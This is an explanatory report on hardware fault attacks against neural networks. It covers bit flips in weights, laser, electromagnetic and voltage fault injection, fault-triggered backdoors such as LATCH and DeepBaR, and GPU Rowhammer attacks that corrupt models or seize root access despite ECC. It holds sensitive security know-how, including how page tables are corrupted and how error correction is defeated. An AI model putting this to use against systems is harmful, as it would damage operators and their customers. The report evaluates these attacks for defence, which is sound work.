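In a floating-point network, one flipped bit can change a decision by making a single weight much larger. Suppose a network that reads road signs has a weight of 0.1 between a neuron in its second-last layer and the score for "speed limit". In FP16, the exponent of 0.1 is 01011. Flipping the middle bit gives 01111, which multiplies the weight by 16 and makes it 1.6, an unremarkable value. If the neuron's output is about 0.1 for ordinary signs, the speed-limit score rises by only 0.15, and most decisions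 stay the same. The attacker then designs a sticker that raises this neuron's output to 5. The sticker would have added 0.5 to the speed-limit score with the original weight, but now it adds 8, enough to make the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

The attacker in this example deliberately chose a bit flip that changes the stored value only moderately. Flipping the top exponent bit would have made the network classify almost everything as a speed limit sign, and someone would have noticed. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the network's input. That is easy with a sticker on a road sign or a mark on an identity document. It is harder with a payment, where the fraudster controls the amount and perhaps the merchant but not the cardholder's history.

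Hommes and colleagues trained a backdoor into the network, then triggered it with a physical fault during inference, so the input contained nothing suspicious.

### Are quantised networks safer?

The arithmetic so far suggests that 8-bit networks should withstand faults better than floating-point ones. Hong and colleagues found this in their digit-recognition networks, where quantising the weights or reducing them to single bits cut the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. Breier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a real electromagnetic pulse. But Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, concluded that quantised networks are "very vulnerable to fault attacks". Most of the disagreement arises because the experiments damaged different things.

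Breier and colleagues loaded weights into a memory chip without ECC, 4 megabytes at a time, and hit the chip with one pulse per block. They call this a single fault, but each pulse corrupted between 6% and 7.5% of the bits, which is at least two million. They then put the damaged block into the network and ran it on an undisturbed GPU. They repeated this for four networks in four number formats. The table gives the percentage of images that some of the damaged networks classified correctly, by the part that was hit. Undamaged, VGG-11 scored about 68%, ResNet-18 about 69% and ResNet-50 about 75%.

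| Network and format | First layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |

The floating-point networks nearly always collapsed. The pulse produced huge weights and also turned about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a block into "not a number", a special code the format uses when all the exponent bits are 1. Any sum that includes this code also becomes "not a number", so the error spreads through the later layers.

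The 8-bit networks did better when the pulse hit some layers, but all of them collapsed when it hit the first layers. VGG-11's 68% is largely due to one layer of about 98 megabytes. By the paper's estimate, a pulse changed only 0.6% of that layer's weights. ResNet-18 is much smaller and had almost no such protection.

The chip's pattern of errors may also have limited the harm to networks with integer weights. Many bytes in the damaged blocks read 11111110 or 11111111. In two's complement, the encoding Breier and colleagues describe, these bytes equal −2 and −1, although the paper treats them as the largest value an integer weight can take. A weight close to zero does far less harm than one at the end of the range. Memory that failed in a different pattern might do more harm to an 8-bit network.

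Gongye and Fei flipped one bit at a time throughout the file that a device loads, which also contains instructions, settings and labels. Their main target was an 8-bit digit classifier compiled for an AMD accelerator design, with a file of about 47,000 bits. They ran each altered file on the real hardware. About 64% of the flips had no effect and 15% caused a slight loss of accuracy. Another 8.7% crashed the program, 8.1% froze the whole system, and 4.5% caused a severe loss of accuracy. The last three add up to 21%, although the abstract says "about 25%".

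Only 0.33% of the bits in the weights and biases were among these points of failure. Most of the earlier studies asked whether one random flip in an 8-bit weight matters, and Gongye and Fei agree with Hong and colleagues that it rarely does. The failures came from everything around the weights. When they tested the same network in TorchScript, a common format for running networks on servers, 41% of the bits were points of failure, but nearly all of those flips crashed the program. Only 0.1% of flips caused a severe loss of accuracy. An attacker who wants an outage could exploit the crashes, but they are close to useless to one who wants a particular payment approved.

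The 21% figure also shouldn't be applied to large networks. Weights and biases made up only about a tenth of this tiny file. Gongye and Fei found a similar overall share of dangerous bits in a second network, but that file was only 10 kilobytes. The weights of an 8-bit ResNet-50 take up around 25 megabytes, and if they make up nearly all of the file, the share of dangerous bits should be much lower.

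Flipping one bit of a scaling factor can also disable an 8-bit network. After each layer, the network divides its results by this factor to fit them back into 8 bits. In one of Gongye and Fei's examples, the factor is 134, or 10000110 in binary. If the top bit flips, the factor becomes 6, and every result comes out about 22 times too large. Most results then end up at the minimum or maximum 8-bit value, which erases the differences that the next layer needs. In ResNet-18, flipping the top bit of a layer's scaling factor reduced the network to random guessing in more than half of the layers. In the larger ResNet-50, 35% of such flips did so.

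A bit flip in an 8-bit weight therefore causes a bounded error only if the scale is intact. Breier and colleagues damaged blocks of weights, so they did not test this weakness. Their networks also used a separate scale for each channel, which is one of the parallel filters in a layer. A flip in one of those scales should spoil only that channel, while a flip in a scale shared by a whole layer would spoil the entire layer.

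Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than either paper's headline. Storing weights as 8-bit integers protects well against a stray flip in a weight and gives some protection against a burst of errors late in a large network. It gives little protection against damage to the first layers, to a shared scale or to the program itself. It also does not stop an attacker who can read the weights and choose which bits to flip, since the network that Rakin and colleagues broke with 13 flips was already quantised.

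## What have attacks with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches shown in the laboratory?

Rakin and colleagues flipped their 13 bits in a simulation, and Breier and colleagues ran their damaged networks on a GPU without aiming any pulses at it. An attacker with a phone or a car computer on the bench would have to disturb the chip that runs the network. Researchers have been doing this since at least 2018, mostly on chips far smaller than the ones used in self-driving cars.

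### A laser and an 8-bit chip

In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) cited autonomous vehicles and banking systems as reasons to worry about faults in neural networks, but their own target was an 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist board. It ran a random network with 19 input, 12 hidden and 10 output neurons. A random network has no right answers, so a "misclassification" could only mean that the fault changed the output.

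The researchers opened the chip's package and aimed a laser at the back of the silicon. They programmed the board to send a signal when an activation function began, and used that signal to time the laser. They injected one fault each time the function ran, changing the pulse's timing until they had targeted every instruction.

With ReLU, the successful fault made the processor skip a jump. The program for ReLU has two branches, one that copies a positive value to the output and one that writes 0. After the first branch, a jump instruction takes the processor past the second. Without the jump, the processor continues into the second branch and overwrites the copied value with 0, so the neuron outputs 0 whatever its input. The same kind of fault let the payment through in the toy network.

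Two older activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, failed differently. Sigmoid turns a neuron's sum x into 1/(1 + e^−x), a number between 0 and 1. The laser made the processor skip the step that negates x, so it computed 1/(1 + e^x) instead. This equals 1 minus the correct value, so for a sum of 2, the output drops from 0.88 to 0.12. The same fault in tanh reverses the sign of the output.

The researchers also attacked softmax, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities. The chip returned either nothing or invalid values, so they could not work out what the fault had done. Hommes and colleagues describe two later, more successful experiments in which a glitch in the chip's clock ended the softmax loop after the first class. The probabilities of all the other classes stayed at 0, and the network put every input in the first class. A fraudster could use this only if the first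 class was the one they wanted.

*DeepLaser* used simulation to estimate the effect on useful networks, which read handwritten digits and had four hidden layers, with 15 to 80 neurons in the last one. The simulated faults hit randomly chosen neurons in that last layer. To change the answer more than half the time, an attacker had to hit at least half of the neurons if they used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. ReLU probably needs more faults because many of its neurons already output 0, so silencing them changes nothing. Even in the smallest layer, an attacker would need about 8 well-timed faults during one inference, or 12 with ReLU, and in the largest layer about 40, or 60 with ReLU.

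*DeepLaser* showed in a physical experiment that a laser can corrupt one neuron on a very simple chip. The researchers called the practical consequences for autonomous vehicles unclear and accepted that many attackers could not use a laser. They suggested voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses as simpler methods. In a follow-up, *Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks* (2019), Hou, Breier and colleagues compared several strategies for placing the faults, using the same four functions.

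### Weights, loops and clocks

Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) found in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that most published attacks existed only in simulation. They then aimed lasers at the flash memory of a 32-bit microcontroller while the processor was loading weights from it. According to Hommes and colleagues, the resulting faults changed bits from 0 to 1. Changing the leftmost bit to 1 makes a positive 8-bit weight negative but doesn't affect a negative weight, whose leftmost bit is already 1. The experimenters could do more damage with fewer faults by ranking the bits first, much as Rakin and colleagues' search does.

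Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, were the first to skip instructions in a complete network on a 32-bit microcontroller, using both a laser and an electromagnetic pulse. Their network sorted small grey pictures of clothes into ten categories and had 70,914 parameters (weights and biases). Its first layer applied 32 filters to the picture, one at a time in a loop. The researchers could end the layer early, leaving the remaining filters unused, by making the processor skip the instruction that sends it back to the start of the loop.

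The network tolerated this surprisingly well. In simulation, ending the loop at the 17th filter discarded almost half of the filters but still left an accuracy of 75% to 82%, depending on the test pictures. The undamaged network scored 77% to 88% on the chip. Stopping at the first filter reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Studies have produced conflicting results on how sensitive the first layers are, and this experiment suggests that the amount of damage within a layer matters too.

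In tests on 100 pictures, real electromagnetic pulses gave almost the same results as the simulation. Some pulses had no effect, and pulses at two points in the loop crashed the board. The laser was much harder to use. The researchers had to open the chip's package and halve its speed, and hitting later filters was so difficult that they tested only the first. But the electromagnetic pulse also worked over only about 1/800 of the chip's area, and as in *DeepLaser*, the device itself signalled when to fire.

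Other groups have attacked networks built into FPGAs by disturbing the clock. Hommes and colleagues describe an attack that steered the network towards several chosen classes by exploiting the fixed order in which the circuit computed them. Another attack made the circuit skip the correct class when it picked the highest score, although the attacker couldn't choose which class replaced it. Both attacks assumed an attacker who knew the hardware design and could control the clock precisely, who is more likely to be a supplier than a car owner.

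### One pulse at a commercial accelerator

The Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator about the size of a USB memory stick, is closer to a product that a company might use. Intel has not published the chip's internal layout. Bhasin, Jap and colleagues (2025) reported repeatable misclassifications on it in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. Hommes and colleagues put their success rate at 21% of injections and describe the attack as black-box. But that two-page paper tested a small network and used several pulses in a row.

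Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, repeated the attack on three full-sized image classifiers, using a single pulse. They removed the stick's casing but left the chip's package closed. They had no timing signal from the chip, so a laptop started the inference and sent the pulse about a second later. The timing error was some milliseconds, too large to target a particular layer.

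After finding a vulnerable spot, the researchers ran 256 trials for each network, firing the pulse either during inference or just before it. Each trial tested the network on 512 photographs. The table gives the rounded percentage of trials with each outcome. "Collapse" means accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points and stayed down, and "smaller change" covers changes of 1 to 50 points.

| Network and timing of pulse | No effect | Smaller change | Collapse | Device failure |
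|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, before | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, before | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, before | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

A single pulse therefore caused a collapse in 18% to 31% of trials. Accuracy fell from over 70% to between 1% and 5%, and the collapse affected every later answer until the researchers reloaded the network. The stick still reported each inference as successful, so software relying on it would not have detected the problem unless it checked the answers in some other way. Device failures are easier to notice because the stick stops responding.

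The pulses before inference came while the stick was idle, with the network already loaded. An attacker who only wants to break the network therefore doesn't have to wait for a particular moment. Checking the weights as they load wouldn't catch the damage, because it happens afterwards.

However, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave. The researchers recorded the full output of ResNet-50 after 22 collapses. In 12, the network gave the same answer for every photograph, but that answer differed between collapses even with identical pulse settings. In the other 10, the answers varied between photographs and were sometimes right. An attacker might have better odds against a network with only two answers, such as "match" and "no match", but the experiment didn't include one.

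In those 12 cases, the outputs had hit the limits of the chip's number format. A damaged scaling factor can cause this, as in Gongye and Fei's example, but damaged weights or instructions might too. Kučerák and colleagues couldn't tell which was the cause.

The rate of 18% to 31% applies only to a vulnerable spot that the researchers chose after a search of about 16,000 trials. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random points before inference, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested only one stick, so an attacker might have to repeat the search on another. They also did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses to measure how often the stick fails on its own. This is a minor concern because, in a smaller repeat of the experiment at another spot, ResNet-50 collapsed in 10 of 64 trials on each of two days, which is hard to explain by random malfunctions.

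### A fault that sets off a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues designed a method called LATCH to make a fault produce an answer the attacker chooses. To use it, the attacker must alter the network before delivery and then be close to the device while it is in use.

The attacker first experiments on an identical board to find a fault that reliably changes one value in a known way. On the 32-bit microcontroller in this study, a suitable fault changed an activation to 127, the highest value a signed 8-bit number can hold. The attacker then plants a backdoor that responds when that activation is 127. The attacker can do this by training the network on some examples with the activation already set to 127 and the label changed to the target class. The researchers did this with 10% of the training data. Alternatively, the attacker can edit the trained network's weights, without any training data, to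 create a path from that activation to the target class's score. This path carries little or nothing until a fault sets the activation to 127.

Without a fault, the altered networks worked normally. Those for handwritten digits were 97% to 99% accurate, and those for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, about 80% to 84%. The table shows how often a single attempt produced the right fault.

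| Images | Where the fault struck | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One pixel of the input | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits | First convolutional layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Second convolutional layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| Digits | One multiply-and-add instruction in the second layer | 13.0% | Not reported |
| Small photographs | Second convolutional layer | 5.8% | 100% |

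Once the fault occurred, the backdoor always produced the attacker's chosen class, so the attack's success depended only on causing the fault. At a success rate of 13%, the first success took a median of six attempts, and 76% of first successes came within ten. At 5.8%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 45% (1 − 0.942^10), if each attempt is independent.

The near-perfect results for voltage glitches come from a board designed for glitching experiments, with the chip running at about 7 million clock ticks per second. Phone processors run at billions of ticks per second, and a slower clock makes it much easier to hit the intended instruction. The code also made the electromagnetic pulse attack on a pixel somewhat easier. The researchers had inserted do-nothing instructions between the loading and storing of the pixel, and the wrong value apparently came from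 their binary code.

Hommes and colleagues also added signals to the program to mark the start and end of the operation they wanted to hit, which a real device wouldn't provide. They argue that the attack would be harder without these signals but still possible, because an attacker could recognise the right moment from the chip's power use. They left that for future work. Until someone demonstrates it, the success rates in the table apply to an attacker who can modify the device's program.

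LATCH needs a planted backdoor, so an owner or passer-by can't use it on a network that nobody has tampered with. When the researchers injected the same kind of fault into an ordinary network, its accuracy didn't change. The paper attributes the photograph network's backdoor to poisoned training data in one place and to edited weights in another, but either method requires access to the network before the attack.

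Someone with that access could instead plant a backdoor that responds to a sticker, and would then never have to touch the car. A fault is harder to notice, because the input looks normal, and almost all of four common backdoor detectors missed the backdoor in the second layer. But the attacker has to be at the device, or leave equipment there, each time they want a wrong answer. The fault also affects only one inference. A camera in a moving car captures a stop sign in many successive frames, so one wrong answer might make no difference. An identity check that accepts a customer from one picture is a better target, if the attacker has first altered the bank's app.

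### Faults during training

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) uses faults to create a backdoor and a picture to trigger it. While a company is fine-tuning an existing network, the attacker uses the ReLU fault from *DeepLaser* to silence every neuron in one layer, but only when the network is training on images of the target class, such as the great grey owl. The network learns to associate the silent layer with owls. Later, the attacker slightly alters any photograph, in up to 200 steps, until it silences the same layer. The network then classifies the photograph as an owl, although a person sees almost no change in it.

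With VGG-19, a large image classifier, the attack worked for 98.3% of photographs when the faults had been in a late layer, but only 6.9% when they had been in an early one. The network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 72.38% to 72.33%. With DenseNet-121, another classifier, the attack worked for 88.9% of photographs after ten passes through the training data. But the network never gave the chosen class a probability above 10%, so a system that ignores uncertain answers would have ignored all of these.

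*DeepBaR* simulated all its faults by setting values to 0 in software. The researchers say that an attacker could do the same with a clock or voltage glitch, since each neuron needs only one skipped instruction. This is doubtful because the attack would need so many skips. A late layer of VGG-19 has about 100,000 ReLU outputs for each picture, and the researchers applied the fault to 90% of the target class, or over a thousand pictures in a typical category. An attacker would need to skip more than 100 million instructions in one pass through the data, unless a single fault could switch off much of the layer at once. The attacker would also have to know when a picture of the target class was being processed. In addition, *DeepLaser* demonstrated the skip on an 8-bit microcontroller, while companies train networks of this size on GPUs.

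An attacker with this much access to a training machine could probably alter the training data or the weights file instead. DeepBaR is better evidence that a network can learn a backdoor from faults than that an attacker could inject them.

### From the bench to a car's computer

None of these experiments attacked a car's computer or a network that drives a car. The networks classified single pictures, whereas a self-driving car has to locate several objects at once and track them as they move. Except for some on FPGAs, the attacks that produced a wrong answer of the attacker's choice also needed a planted backdoor and a signal to time the fault, which an attacker would have to obtain separately.

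The experiments on the Intel stick are the most relevant to cars because they used large networks on a commercial accelerator, without opening the package or timing the pulse precisely. A car's accelerator is a different chip, perhaps with better protection, but it uses the same kind of silicon logic and memory, so it may not be immune. An attacker with a spare unit running on a bench could plausibly find a spot where a pulse makes the network fail, given thousands of attempts.

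The cost of equipment is unlikely to stop these attacks. In *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really*, Breier and Hou (2022) found that fault injection equipment often costs less than a thousand dollars, and they considered the attacks practical in many situations where the attacker can reach the device. That is fair for a chip on a bench, but in a car the attacker also has to get the coil to the chip. On the stick, the coil had to be almost touching the package, and the worst results came from small areas of it.

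Crashes are a further obstacle. Between 12% and 40% of the pulses at the stick's vulnerable spot made it stop responding, and in most test conditions these crashes were nearly as common as collapses, or more common. The stick crashed more often when it worked on several pictures at once, as it probably would in a real product. With ResNet-50, about 48% of pulses during inference then caused a crash, compared with about 25% when it handled one picture at a time. An attacker who wants a wrong answer is therefore quite likely to get no answer, which the rest of the car can detect.

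A pulse aimed at a parked car would achieve nothing if the car loads a clean copy of its network each time it starts, since reloading the network repaired every collapse on the stick. The attacker would then have to strike while the computer is running. But faults that defeat the start-up checks can let an attacker install altered software that stays in the car, and researchers have used voltage glitches in this way against real car computers.

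## Can an attacker corrupt a network's memory without touching the machine?

Rowhammer needs only a program running on the same machine as the network, so an attacker can use it from another country, whereas lasers, coils and glitching tools have to be close to the chip. Rowhammer flips bits in the memory chips next to the processor, which hold a large network's weights during inference. Researchers had been attacking ordinary computers this way for about a decade before anyone managed it on a separate graphics card, in 2025. By August 2026 they could take control of a whole computer through its GPU, even with error correction on.

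### Charge that leaks

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells many times a second by reading the row and writing the same values back.

The chip has to activate a whole row to read even one number in it. Each activation makes charge leak slightly faster from the neighbouring rows. Suppose a weak cell loses its value after 12,000 activations of a neighbouring row. An ordinary program might activate that row a few hundred times before the next refresh, which does no harm. A Rowhammer program activates it more than 12,000 times, and the refresh then writes the wrong value back to the weak cell. The attacker never writes to the victim's row and doesn't need permission to access it.

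The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite experiments in which the first flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Since DDR4, memory makers have built in a countermeasure called target row refresh. A circuit in the chip looks for rows with unusually many activations and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. But it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overwhelm it by activating many decoy rows as well.

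Graphics cards have their own memory, usually GDDR, or HBM in the largest data-centre models. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues explain why this memory seemed harder to attack than CPU memory. A GPU waits about four times as long as a CPU for data from memory, so a simple hammering program is too slow. The card they studied also refreshed its memory every 23 milliseconds, compared with every 32 to 64 for CPU memory, so an attacker had less time between refreshes. And NVIDIA doesn't publish how memory addresses correspond to physical rows, so an attacker can't look up which data are stored next to each other.

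The researchers solved the speed problem by using the GPU's ability to run thousands of small tasks at once. While some tasks waited for memory, others sent requests, which raised the activation rate about sevenfold. They timed reads to work out which addresses shared a bank (a section of a memory chip that opens one row at a time). The weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 activations, close to the figure for DDR4. GPU memory was no more resistant to bit flips than CPU memory, but it was harder to hammer fast enough.

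### Eight flips on one card

Lin and colleagues tested three NVIDIA GPUs with ECC turned off: an RTX A6000 workstation card and an RTX 3080 laptop GPU, both with GDDR6 memory, and a rented A100 data-centre GPU with HBM. They hammered four banks on each, for 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank, and the other two GPUs produced none. Four banks are about 1% of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, so at the same rate the whole card would have nearly 800 weak bits.

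They then used the flips to attack a neural network. The attacker and the victim shared the A6000, and both used a common memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. When the attacker released a piece of memory with a weak bit, the manager gave it to the victim, which stored its weights there.

The researchers tried four of the eight flips on five standard image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each flip and network, they made 50 attempts, moving the network's data each time so that a different weight lay on the weak bit, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight and reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.26% to 0.02% and 0.08%. The other two hit the mantissa and left it at 80.24%. The researchers also tried networks with 32-bit weights, but none of their flips fell on the top exponent bit, so the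 damage was small.

Reporting the worst of 50 attempts is reasonable because a saboteur can also keep trying. The 50 attempts took about half an hour for each network. With one of the destructive flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy over 99% of the accuracy. The researchers could measure the network's accuracy after each attempt, but a real attacker would have to send test inputs to the victim's service or guess.

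The attacker also could not choose which wrong answers the network gave. *GPUHammer* is therefore good evidence that another customer on a shared graphics card could ruin a network, but the attack would be of little use to a fraudster who wants one payment approved.

### From a spoiled model to the whole computer

Three further attacks, which The Hacker News (2026) reported together in April, showed that the eight flips on a single card were not peculiar to that card. Hu and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA GPUs and found nearly all the A6000s among them vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per bank on their main setup, though a later comparison by Lin and colleagues gives the figure as 94.8. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also attacked a consumer card. Tom's Hardware reports totals of 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. The third attack, *GPUBreach*, came from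 the Toronto group behind *GPUHammer*.

All three aimed at the GPU's page tables instead of a network's weights. A page table is a list that tells the GPU which pages, or blocks, of physical memory a program may use. Suppose an entry sends the attacker's program to page 8, which is 1000 in binary. If the second bit flips, the entry becomes 1100, and the program now has access to page 12. If page 12 holds one of the attacker's page tables, the program can rewrite that table and give itself access to any page on the card. Getting the right tables into the right places is hard, and much of the work in these papers went into that.

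A page table entry can also point to the computer's main memory, outside the GPU. Hu and colleagues used this to read and change all of that memory. Their attack and *GeForge* work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card may use. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in BIOS settings, the options that control how a computer starts.

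*GPUBreach* succeeds even with the IOMMU on, when the GPU can reach only the memory it shares with NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the card. The driver used values from that memory without checking them. The researchers planted false values there that made the driver overwrite protected data, which gave them root access, or full administrator control. NVIDIA could stop this last step by making the driver check the values it receives, but that would not prevent the bit flips or protect other data on the card.

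For a neural network, this kind of access is much more dangerous than a random flip, because the attacker no longer depends on where the weak bits are. *GPUBreach* changed a single instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's math library running on the GPU. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The attack didn't change the weights, so checking them would not have revealed it.

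The experiment only made the networks fail. But someone who can write anywhere in GPU memory could presumably also change specific bits in the weights, including the 84 that Rakin and colleagues needed for a backdoor in their simulation. A backdoor would be far more useful to a fraudster than a network that fails. An attacker with this access could also steal secrets from other programs. In 44 of 1,000 trials, the researchers recovered the private key that another program was using to set up an encrypted connection.

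### Enough flips to defeat error correction

These attacks all assumed that ECC was off, and they flipped so few bits that two flips would rarely fall close enough together to defeat it. In a July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA cited the *GPUHammer* paper as showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem".

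*GPUThor* produced far more flips. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU had been merging many of the attackers' repeated requests into one activation, and that the memory's countermeasure acted much less often than earlier work had assumed. They used both findings to activate the rows next to the victim far more often than the decoys. The table shows their results for four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, after hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours each. An ECC block in the table is 16 bytes of data, which these cards appear to protect with one extra byte.

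| Card | Flips with the *GPUHammer* method | Flips with the *GPUThor* method | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |

On the same card, the new method therefore produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. The paper and the press also cite about 23,500 times, but that figure compares the A5000, the most vulnerable card, with the original result on the A6000.

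ECC can repair only one wrong bit in a block, so the attack needs blocks with two or three flips. The researchers could test this only on the A6000, which they owned, because they couldn't turn on ECC in the three rented cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore wrongly reports that the attack gained root access with ECC turned on in all four cards.

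With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, or about one an hour. The Hacker News reports 11 errors in a day from a single bank. Since the card needs a reset after each error, Lin and colleagues estimate that a sustained attack in a cloud could make the machine unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, the card is also marked as eligible for warranty replacement, so an operator might mistake the attack for ordinary wear.

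The same campaign found one block with three bit flips. Three wrong bits can produce the same ECC result as a single error in a different bit. The ECC circuit then flips that fourth bit and records a successful correction, and the program continues with wrong data. The researchers used this block to corrupt a page table and gain root access, even with the IOMMU on.

They also found a way to exploit blocks with two flips. After the card detects such an error, programs on it keep running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them, which gives a prepared attacker time to use the corrupted page table. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions, but this attack gave root access only with the IOMMU off.

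| Attack | Demonstrated result | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | Another user's network ruined | Off | Makes no difference |
| *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* | Control of the whole computer | Off | Off |
| *GPUBreach* | Control of the whole computer | Off | On or off |
| *GPUThor*, two flips in a block | Control of the whole computer | On | Off |
| *GPUThor*, three flips in a block | Control of the whole computer | On | On or off |

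Every attack in the table also requires the attacker to run a program on the target GPU, though an ordinary user account is enough. The takeovers don't require the victim to share the GPU with a stranger. In the experiments with ECC on, Lin and colleagues assumed a computer with a single tenant, where the attacker could be a contractor with a limited account or someone who wrote a program that the owner had downloaded.

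### What ECC costs and still prevents

Many owners leave ECC off because it takes up memory and slows the card down. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues found that turning ECC on in an A6000 slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced the rate at which the card could move data by up to 12%. ECC also took up 6.5% of the memory, about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. Their later papers give 6.25%, or two extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

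ECC still gives a good deal of protection despite this drawback. It would have repaired all eight bit flips in *GPUHammer*, so the simple attack on a network's weights fails. To change a weight without anyone noticing, an attacker needs three flips in the same 16 bytes, and the search with ECC on found only one such block in four memory banks. The weight would also have to be in that block.

ECC also makes a takeover much slower. With ECC off, *GPUThor* took 1.1 minutes on the A6000 from start to finish, compared with almost 22 hours for the older hammering method. With ECC on, finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. That delay gives the operator time to notice something, though four days is not long for an intruder who already has an account on the machine.

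The card counts the errors it corrects, so the operator can look for a sudden rise. This is a weak warning because the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a block with three flips registers as an ordinary correction. An attacker can also avoid crashing the card while searching by finding the bits in a block one at a time.

So keeping ECC on makes sense, but it is no longer enough on these four models if untrusted users can run programs there. The Hacker News reports that the researchers advise operators not to share GPUs between customers and to restrict untrusted programs. Stronger error correction, or memory that counts each row's activations, would address the cause, but an owner can't add either to an existing card.

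The researchers told NVIDIA about *GPUThor* on 29 April 2026. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August, and the exploit code is due to become public on 15 November. The code for *GPUHammer* and *GPUBreach* is already public. When the first attack appeared in 2025, TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that nobody was actively exploiting it. All the flips described here happened in researchers' tests, on cards they owned or rented.

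### From workstation cards to banks and cars

A bank's exposure depends first on who can run programs on its GPUs. If it rents time on a GDDR6 card that strangers also use, it is in the same position as the victim in *GPUHammer*. A bank with its own servers doesn't share cards with strangers, but its teams may share them with each other, and a takeover needs only one malicious or compromised account.

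Some ways of sharing a GPU are safer than taking turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card's memory so that different customers' data are never in the same memory bank. Confidential computing assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Lin and colleagues reason that either arrangement would stop their attack on another customer's network, because the attacker could no longer hammer rows next to the victim's data, but they left testing this for later. Their reasoning doesn't cover the takeover attacks, in which the attacker corrupts their own page table. *GPUBreach* lists whether its attack would work under either arrangement as unknown.

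The type of memory matters as much as the sharing. Large data-centre GPUs use HBM, and no experiment in this series has flipped a bit in it. *GPUHammer* failed on the A100, and *GPUThor* failed on the A30. Lin and colleagues also got no flips from several GPUs with GDDR memory, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. As far as anyone has shown, a bank that runs its fraud model on any of these GPUs is safe from the published attacks.

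These failures are weak evidence that the cards are immune. *GPUThor* tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of them. The A6000 seemed highly resistant in 2025, when it produced two flips per bank, but a year later a better method produced over 14,000. Other researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in an older generation of HBM after about 20,000 activations, not many more than GDDR6 needs. Newer HBM and GDDR7 chips have some built-in error correction, which repairs single flips and so may hide a weakness that a stronger attack would expose.

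Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an unrepairable memory error to the program that hit it, so an attacker can't stop everyone's work as easily as on an A6000. But a block with three flipped bits would still go undetected.

The results are less informative about cars. Car computers commonly use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, and the processor and GPU share it. LPDDR isn't inherently safer. The lowest threshold that Hu and colleagues cite, 4,800 activations, is for LPDDR4, and an earlier attack used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in the phone's memory. But the hammering methods for the A6000 depend on the layout and countermeasures of its GDDR6 chips, so an attacker would have to develop new methods for a car.

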